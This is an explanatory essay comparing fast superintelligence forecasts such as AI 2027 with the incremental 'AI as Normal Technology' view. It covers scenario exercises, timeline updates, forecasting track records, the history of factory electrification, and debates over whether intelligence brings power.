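# Superintelligence or incremental AI: two expected paths and their effects on security, science, production and finance

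## What separates the two trajectories

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, each program did a single job. Since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, the best-known systems have been large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can answer questions and write software. Increasingly, they also work as agents, carrying out tasks with many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers disagree about how far AI will advance and how soon.

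Most forecasts lean towards one of two paths. On the superintelligence trajectory, AI soon takes over the work of improving AI, surpasses the best human minds at nearly everything and changes the world within years. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025) is the best-known version. On the incremental trajectory, which the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) defends, AI improves and spreads step by step, as electricity and computers did, and its large effects take decades to arrive. Both sides are looking at the same systems, and some of their disagreement is about terminology, but they also differ over how fast those systems will improve and how much scientific research AI can take over.

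### Ability and effect

Narrow AI is designed for one task or field, however well it performs there. Stockfish, a free chess program, beats every human grandmaster but cannot play draughts. AlphaFold, from the company Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical units, which no biologist can do by inspection, but it cannot help with questions outside molecular biology. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document for British ministries, describes AlphaFold as closer to an expert system for proteins than to a general scientific tool, because the method depends on plentiful training data, which many sciences lack.

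Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Definitions vary. The Government Office for Science's glossary requires human-level performance at *most* cognitive tasks, but an annex cites a definition that requires it at *any* cognitive task a person can do. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), requires only the level of the median person on most such tasks. It adds that the first system to reach that level will be far above human level at many of them, because today's models already are.

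Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, because each excels in a single domain. By their definition, a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so perhaps ten times faster. They fix the year because better tools make people more capable, and the human team could otherwise pass any test by first building a superintelligence and handing it the problem. Other forecasters mean only that a system beats individual experts in every field, so two people can expect the same machine and disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

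Narrow AI, general AI (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by what a system can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effect. The term covers any AI whose impact on society rivals that of the industrial revolution, whatever its design. A superintelligence that was never used would not be transformative. The Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to fixate on the threshold of AGI, partly because AI could transform society well before anyone reaches it.

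Estimates by Genewein and colleagues make this plausible. They estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation and algorithms become about three times as efficient, so the computing cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold annually. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if no better model ever appeared, almost anyone could then buy work that only the richest laboratories can afford now. The two exponential trends may not hold for ten years, but they think much of the conclusion would still hold if the trends stopped after five.

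### Speed and scope

In this dispute, speed means how fast AI improves. It is easy to confuse with diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through firms, governments and daily life after its invention. A person can expect fast improvement and slow diffusion, or the reverse. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) offers five tests for telling a rupture from a continuation of earlier technology. One test, about improvement, is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. Another, mostly about diffusion, is whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years or break down within months.

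Scope is the more ambiguous term because people use it in two senses. One is generality, or whether developers are trying to build a system for one field or for all of them. The other is research scope, or how much of the research process AI can carry out, from writing code and analysing data to choosing the question, designing the experiment and handling the apparatus.

An AI system can easily be general without being able to do much research, or the reverse. In the UK scenarios where progress slows, the AI of 2030 handles nearly every kind of digital work, but its research role is modest because people still supply the new ideas. Conversely, software that could only devise, run and interpret machine-learning experiments would be no use to a lawyer or a cook, yet it might automate much of the research that produces better AI.

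The scope of research that AI can do matters because the superintelligence trajectory largely rests on recursive self-improvement. In this loop, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. The loop can stall at any step that AI does not speed up, which forecasters call a bottleneck. The Government Office for Science expects full automation of AI research to require two abilities that remain hard, original insight and skill at tasks whose results nobody can check quickly, such as framing a hypothesis. It warns that without them, decisions become the slow step in a laboratory where everything else runs at machine speed.

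Progress in AI can be fast or slow, and the resulting systems can be general or narrow, which gives four combinations. *The future of AI* (2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, covers two of them with a single variable. Either automated research drives rapid growth towards autonomous, general-purpose agents, or progress plateaus and gives way to narrower systems for particular applications. Linking a plateau to narrower systems makes some commercial sense, since a company whose general agent disappoints will try to sell specialised ones, but the variable leaves out fast progress in narrow systems and slow progress towards general ones.

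| | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Plateau, from the Centre for Future Generations: general agents disappoint, while specialised ones for accounting or coding find buyers | Slow Burn, from the Government Office for Science: assistants for all kinds of digital work, whose progress slows after 2028 |
| **Fast progress** | AlphaFold: near-laboratory accuracy for many proteins within two years of its first public contest | Take-off, from the Centre for Future Generations: AI agents run AI research and overtake human experts in most fields |

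The AlphaFold cell describes something that has already happened. DeepMind first entered AlphaFold in 2018 in a biennial contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. By 2020, a second version matched the laboratory results for many of the proteins. This progress was very fast, but it did not carry over to chemistry in general, let alone to law. "Tool AI Pathway" (2025), from the nonprofit Foresight Institute, describes a future partly along these lines, in which powerful but controllable systems deliver many of the benefits that people associate with AGI. Those systems have limited agency but are not necessarily narrow, since a program could work across every field and still act only when told to.

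*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, deliberately separates how fast AI progresses from how general it becomes. It sets out four speeds (progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates) and varies the mix of abilities within each. In one variant of a stall, AI gets better at coding, theorem proving and supporting medical diagnosis, with little benefit to anything else. In another, simple agents can be trusted with small errands on a computer. This seems the better way to lay out the possibilities, because it keeps a finding about speed from being mistaken for a finding about generality.

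### How the scenario exercises use these questions

Governments have started to plan around such scenarios. The Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, grouped under three trajectories of technical progress. The trajectories differ consistently in both how generally able AI is and how far it automates AI research.

| Trajectory to 2030 | What AI can do | AI's part in AI research | Scenarios |
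|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Speeds the work up but does not fully automate it | Slow Burn; Open Frontier |
| Progress continues | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Does a large share, with diminishing returns as computing power and good data run short | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy |
| Progress takes off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Automates it and sets off rapid recursive improvement | Take-Off |

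Two of the scenarios in the table, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, describe the same AI in nearly identical words: it can do most of what a remote worker does and finish jobs that would take a skilled person a month. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, new roles appear and unemployment holds steady through an economic boom. In Transformation Economy, firms hand whole projects to AI, unemployment in Britain climbs to recession levels, and the loss of wages and consumer demand cancels nearly all the growth that the technology should have brought. The scenarios differ in how firms use AI, who owns it and how far countries cooperate. A finance ministry therefore couldn't predict most of what it wants to know from a correct forecast of AI's abilities alone.

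The UK exercise also leaves out a real standstill, which Hobbs and colleagues include. Even the lowest score on its five-point capability scale means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

The Centre for Future Generations also has five scenarios, each with two endings: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off. They differ mainly in speed and in whether one actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. The Centre began with nine yes-or-no conditions, which allow 512 combinations, and discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. One of the nine conditions is automated AI research, which it defines as agents able to speed up the entire research process at least threefold.

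Much of the difference between the scenarios comes from how far AI speeds up its own development. It does so in Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off, but barely helps in Plateau. Big AI falls in between. Its agents make research about 50 per cent faster than in 2024, but they cannot come up with promising hypotheses, and the companies turn to products. Even in Take-off, the acceleration starts slowly. By mid-2026 agents have doubled the pace of work on algorithms, yet overall innovation is up only 1.5 times because the companies lack the computing power to run more experiments. Near-full automation comes two years later.

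Self-accelerating research thus drives three of the Centre's five futures and only one of the UK's. These counts don't show how likely it is, because neither body assigns probabilities and the Centre chose its set partly for usefulness. For example, the Centre left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, but says this was not because they were unlikely. Hobbs and colleagues consulted experts who had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of AI progress to 2030, and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of their four speeds.

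That conclusion used information up to October 2025, and AI has since progressed faster than the slow end of the range. In the stall scenario, Hobbs and colleagues projected that AI in 2030 would complete, half the time, software tasks that take a human expert four hours. The Government Office for Science reports that the research organisation METR measured about 12 hours by February 2026, up from four minutes in March 2024. The Office rightly cautions that such tests cover structured software work with easily checked results, and are weaker evidence about messier jobs. Still, progress did not stop at the 2025 level, at least in software. The Centre's Plateau scenario, in which progress was to flatten further by late 2026, has also proved too slow.

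Both trajectories start from what AI can do in December 2026, which is a great deal in some kinds of work. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has recently proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, moved a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. But in its June 2026 assessment, the Government Office for Science noted that models still make errors that developers cannot reliably eliminate, have no natural way to keep learning from experience once in use, and are much worse at designing experiments than at mathematics or code. Robots lag well behind software. Most organisations have hardly begun to use AI. The Office estimates that about one in four firms use it, and that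 fewer than a third of employees in those firms do.

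## The case for a fast path to superintelligence

Many people who work on AI safety, and a good number at AI companies, expect superintelligence within a few years. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits their view into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Someone can accept some of these claims without the others. For example, they could expect AI to take over AI research by 2028 and still think the gains will be small, or that laws and factories will hold superintelligence back for a generation.

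### The reasons for each claim

The argument that automated research leads to superintelligence dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and people would fall far behind. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge includes this condition when he quotes the passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

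The argument holds only if each machine can improve on its predecessor by enough to keep the process going, and it gives no dates. Today's forecasters think the loop could start earlier, with a machine that is very good at AI research but doesn't surpass people at everything, and they base their dates on measured trends. The most prominent trend is in the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Williams notes that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50 per cent success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. At four months per doubling, a time horizon of one working day would grow to about eight working weeks in under two years.

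AI agents that can do eight-week tasks may also be able to complete much longer projects. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) points out that very few jobs take a year in the way that fixing one bug takes an hour, because most big software projects are bundles of smaller ones. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them could act as managers, dividing up a project of any size and delegating the pieces. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project into self-contained pieces might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, and can keep far more thorough records than a human team would.

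The main reason to expect superintelligence soon afterwards is that nobody has found a ceiling at the human level. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, give the example of Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, expects language models' improvement to level off eventually, but sees no compelling argument that it will do so just short of human ability.

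Pinker, a psychologist, objects that intelligence is not a single quantity, since any system is good at some problems and bad at others. He adds that a system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that translation, poetry and political forecasting have improved together from one generation of models to the next, often without special training in each. That is a decent answer to the first objection, but it does little to answer the second. A Go program can practise against itself at machine speed and get each result immediately, while a drug trial has to wait for patients to get better.

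Part of the case that superintelligence would transform the world rests on how many AIs could run at once. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly gains from cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms by the growth in hardware spending, which is 2.5-fold a year. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so where one copy of an AI can run today, more copies could run than there are people. Forecasters who imagine such a workforce describe a century of technological progress in a decade and an industrial explosion in which robots build more robots.

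The other part replies to people who list things that AI can't do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that such lists will no longer matter once AI has gone through a loop of self-improvement, which the group expects within two to ten years. This may be right, but it makes the claim of rapid transformation depend on the other two claims. There is little direct evidence for it, because nobody has yet been able to observe how a superintelligence deals with planning law, an overloaded electricity grid or customers who don't want it.

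### The milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the argument into a story with specific dates about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the story's four technical milestones.

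| Milestone | Definition | How many times faster algorithms improve than with people alone | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding for AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The company can run 30 copies per human researcher on 5% of its computing power | 5 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the best human AI researcher's whole job, including the choice of experiments, with the same advantages in speed and numbers | 25 | August 2027 |
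| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpasses the best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher | 250 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Surpasses the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice the gap between that person and the median professional | 2,000 | December 2027 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, yet they expect overall research progress to be only five times faster, because someone still has to decide which experiments to run, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. Most of the later acceleration in their forecast therefore comes from AI that can make those decisions well, an ability researchers call research taste.

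To estimate the time between milestones, they first ask how long people would need to get from one to the next with a fixed stock of computers and no help from the new AI. They then shorten that time using the multipliers in the table, which rise gradually between milestones. For example, they think people would probably need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, although there is a 15 per cent chance that the first such coder would already be such a researcher. With AI doing a growing share of the work, the four years shrink to about four months. The next two gaps would take people 19 and 95 years, but these also shrink to months with AI. The median forecast for superintelligence is April 2028, about a year after the superhuman coder.

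The margins of error are huge. For the 95-year gap, the 80 per cent interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that they relied heavily on intuition because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. A one-year takeoff is therefore a middle estimate in a very wide range, though the story's dated chapters can make it seem more certain.

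### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. Then coding agents improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone than a superhuman coder, is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

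By August the three forecasters' median dates for an automated coder were still more than two years apart. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All three assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

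Their favourite method in August starts from uplift, or how many times faster software engineers at the leading companies work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, so the gain over working without AI was 1. He expected that gain to double every five months and thought that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, or a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The starting figure is uncertain, however. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, while METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that it thought underestimated uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

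The forecast dates moved much closer in less than three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65 per cent chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which would be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

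METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed their minds most. They inferred from it that AI had made the company's progress about 1.7 times faster, which their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance by November. By this measure, reality was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. They then tried several quick extrapolations to estimate when there would be a superhuman AI researcher. Extending the recent rise in research taste gives July or September 2027, extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their older model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027.

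These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most rely on recent data from one company, whose managers had most of METR's key evidence redacted. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors but doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. Cotra (2026) shares their alarm, and calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

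### Four routes past human level

*AI 2027* relies on one route to superintelligence, the automation of AI research. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence and expect developers to pursue them in parallel.

Scaling means more computing power, bigger models and more data. It is the only route with a track record that forecasters can extrapolate, and a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute would multiply it a thousandfold in three years. But more computation does not automatically bring more intelligence. Brute-force search fails even at chess, and good chess programs succeed by searching cleverly. Developers may also run out of good human-written text later this decade, though they can have models generate training data or learn by acting in simulations. Genewein and colleagues still find it hard to deny that millions or billions of systems,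 each running far faster than a person thinks, would amount to superintelligence, even if no individual system rose above human level. Their main doubt is whether the supply of money, chips and energy can keep growing for long enough.

New methods are the least predictable route. Developers now train a large network mostly on text and other material that people produced, refine it and then freeze it. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this approach won't produce even human-level AI. Researchers are already working on some of the missing pieces, such as memory without a fixed limit and the ability to keep learning while in use. A deeper problem may be that systems that learn mainly from human concepts are poor at forming new ones from raw data, which is a large part of how science advances. Solving that could take an entirely different design, and no one can predict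 when researchers might find one.

Large collectives of AIs could achieve things that no single AI could, just as a research institute can solve problems that no single scholar could. An AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every worker, so a company of AIs would need fewer layers of management than a human one. But human groups do well partly because their members know different things, and it is an open question whether thousands of copies of one language model would gain as much from working together.

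Genewein and colleagues extend Good's route, recursive improvement, beyond AI that writes better code or designs better chips. AI can also produce better training data for its successors. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by learning from games against itself while its design stayed the same. Groups of AIs can also specialise, then use the resources this saves to grow and specialise further. Any of these loops might keep accelerating or stall. One obstacle is that developers need tests that show whether a system has become more capable in general once it is already better than the people judging it, and nobody knows how to build such tests quickly enough.

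Having four routes makes it more likely that AI will eventually get well past human level, because if one fails, the others remain open. It is much weaker evidence of when that will happen, and Genewein and colleagues give no date. They think progress might keep accelerating over the next few years, but also that today's approach may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

### The forecasting record

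Forecasts of AI's abilities have been easier to check than forecasts of its effects, and people who expected fast progress have mostly predicted those abilities better. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, who have a proven record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. The tournament also asked about three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent from the experts.

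Even people who follow AI for a living have been too cautious in predicting its progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. After METR's 12-hour result in February, she raised her December forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's result is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough.

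Kokotajlo also wrote a forecast in 2021 of how AI would develop up to 2026, and it has held up well. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his co-author Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, mentions a few misses. The forecast expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

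Progress has so far been somewhat slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that it was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. They had expected a score of 85 per cent on one standard test of software repair by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion they had expected. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which matters most to the scenario, was well behind the forecast, partly because they had overestimated it at the start, but it is the measure they now think is ahead of the forecast.

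Their predictions about politics and public opinion have been less accurate. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority. The forecasters concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this does not seem to have happened, and that their largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI. Together with the missing propaganda, this suggests that they understand the technology better than how societies respond to it, which is a weakness in a view that predicts the transformation of the world.

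The optimists' record looks weaker over a longer period. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Success with short-term questions also doesn't settle who is right about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far and their views about long-term risks, including those from AI.

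### Whether the odds should start low

Critics also argue that the view should be given very low odds before any of this evidence is weighed. Crazy things rarely happen, as Williams puts it, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The view forecasts the largest and fastest change in human history, and expects it within a few years.

In the 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to quantify this objection. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on how one defines them. If the future is about as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky replies that ours is plainly not a typical century. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and people have been trying to build thinking machines only since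 the 1950s. If they had tried and failed for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely, but after only a few decades of trying, it is still possible that the problem is fairly easy. Based on little more than the length and scale of the effort so far, a report that Karnofsky cites put the chance of AGI at 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100.

This is a good argument for taking the subject seriously, but it doesn't justify a forecast of 2027. Karnofsky admits that two centuries of steady economic growth made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. An 8 per cent chance spread evenly over fifteen years is about half a percentage point a year. To raise that to even odds for one particular year, a forecaster would need evidence nearly two hundred times as likely to appear if the forecast were right as if it were wrong. The calculation is crude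 because spending on AI has soared since 2021, raising the chance of success in any one year.

AI has since won Olympiad gold, which superforecasters had thought about 2 per cent likely. Williams also reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results are very strong evidence that AI will surpass the best people at a wide range of intellectual work. They are much weaker evidence that the world will change within a year or two of that, because a proof doesn't need a factory, licence or customer. Williams, who leans towards scepticism, thinks the best objections show at most that the fast view is wrong about speed and scale, not about direction.

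## The case for incremental change

The fast view has the least evidence for its last step, in which a very capable machine changes the world, and the incremental view focuses on that step. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent. They later wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made this contrast clear enough.

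The essay's title is a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that today's AI is a tool. The prediction is that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that its large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. The prescription is that people should treat AI as a tool and stay in control of it, which Narayanan and Kapoor think requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They present the prediction as their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Combining a forecast with advice makes the view harder to test, because a loss of control over AI could mean either that the forecast was wrong or that people ignored the advice.

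### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns them into products, and adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use one. They often reserve the word diffusion for the last stage, in which organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of the technology. In an example from Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool in large numbers.

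Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give each stage an example, a way to measure it and a limit on its speed.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks, or standard tests | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | A capable system may still be unreliable |
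| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users take time to learn, and safety comes first |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

In *Lab vs. Life*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman works through the essay's examples. An AI that passes the bar exam has shown that it can recall and apply the law, but lawyers spend little of their day on anything like an exam. After only three hours of practice against itself, AlphaZero was better at chess than any human in history. Self-driving cars have to practise on real roads, and they took more than two decades to develop. A sepsis-detection program from Epic, a maker of medical software, seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

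People change their habits slowly even where there is no danger. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Institutions can change even more slowly. In a later guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the disadvantages of keeping it are obvious.

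The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. Much of what a firm knows is a trade secret or exists only in its employees' heads, so AI can acquire it only at work. New medical or economic knowledge may require experiments on people, which societies rightly limit. If this is correct, each generation of AI has to spread before the next can improve much. So far, that has not been true of mathematics and programming, where AI can get feedback in the laboratory from a proof checker or a set of tests. The argument is much stronger for medicine, management and public policy.

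### How factories changed to electricity

Narayanan illustrates the last stage with the electrification of factories. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructs it from the accounts of engineers and factory owners who witnessed it. In a typical American factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

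Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and changed nothing else, so a single motor might drive more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s some owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up no more than about 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving hardly mattered.

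The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space the shafts had filled, and let in light and air. In 1901 a Columbia professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

But those gains depended on much more than motors. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines around electric motors, and a 1928 textbook still described this as only a trend. Electricity companies had to build large power stations, because in 1909 nearly two thirds of factories' motor capacity still ran on power they generated themselves. The best layouts needed new buildings, and few owners wanted to write off equipment that still worked. Tim Harford adds in the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately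 change manufacturing?* that factories also had to change how they recruited, trained and paid people, because workers now had more freedom to set their own pace.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

By Devine's figures, output per hour rose by only 12 per cent in the decade to 1919, when electricity overtook steam, and by 72 per cent in the decade after that. Harford notes that new limits on immigration contributed alongside electricity, because they made workers more expensive and so gave owners more reason to hire skilled people and use them well.

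Other technologies also had delayed effects. An article in the IMF's magazine (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830 because steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David responded in 1990 with the history of electricity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a post on the blog Faster, Please!, recounts that only 3 per cent of homes had electric light at the turn of the twentieth century, two decades after the invention of the light bulb.

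This history is good evidence that even a very useful technology can take decades to have its full effect. However, some of the delay occurred because electrical technology was still immature. The cheaper, simpler motors that run on alternating current went on sale only in 1892, and the steam turbines that made central power stations economical became the main source of generation only around 1917. AI is improving much faster than motors did, and it reaches people through computers and networks they already have. Those differences should shorten the delay, but they do little to overcome owners' reluctance to scrap equipment that works, or to change laws and jobs designed for an older technology.

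### Power and intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a superintelligence would be as powerful as its forecasters expect. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are genetically almost identical to their distant ancestors but have far more control over the world, so that control must come from technology rather than better brains. A machine's power would therefore depend on what people connected it to and let it do, and greater intelligence would not automatically increase it.

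Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, similarly argues that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Few people would accept that conclusion or picture a machine version of Stalin when they imagine a superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", partly because the concept relies on a single scale of intelligence for animals, people and machines. They don't think anyone can define such a scale, let alone measure it. They also think future AI should be compared with people who use AI, because people absorb every new tool into what they can do. Those are the people it will compete with, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it will be more intelligent than them.

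"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks. Chess is one, because fast calculation decides the game. In many other areas, the paper argues, chance limits performance and people are already close to that limit. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

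The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects that the comparison with people who use AI is true by definition, since it credits every improvement in AI to the people. Chess shows how this can mislead. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one person and one computer. He maintained until at least 2017 that such teams could beat the strongest computer playing alone, but the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a chess player can now hardly do better than defer to the machine, so their case depends on how many other tasks turn out like chess.

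Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept much of the criticism. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that more of it may not always bring more power. But like Alexander, they see no reason why AI should stop close to the human level.

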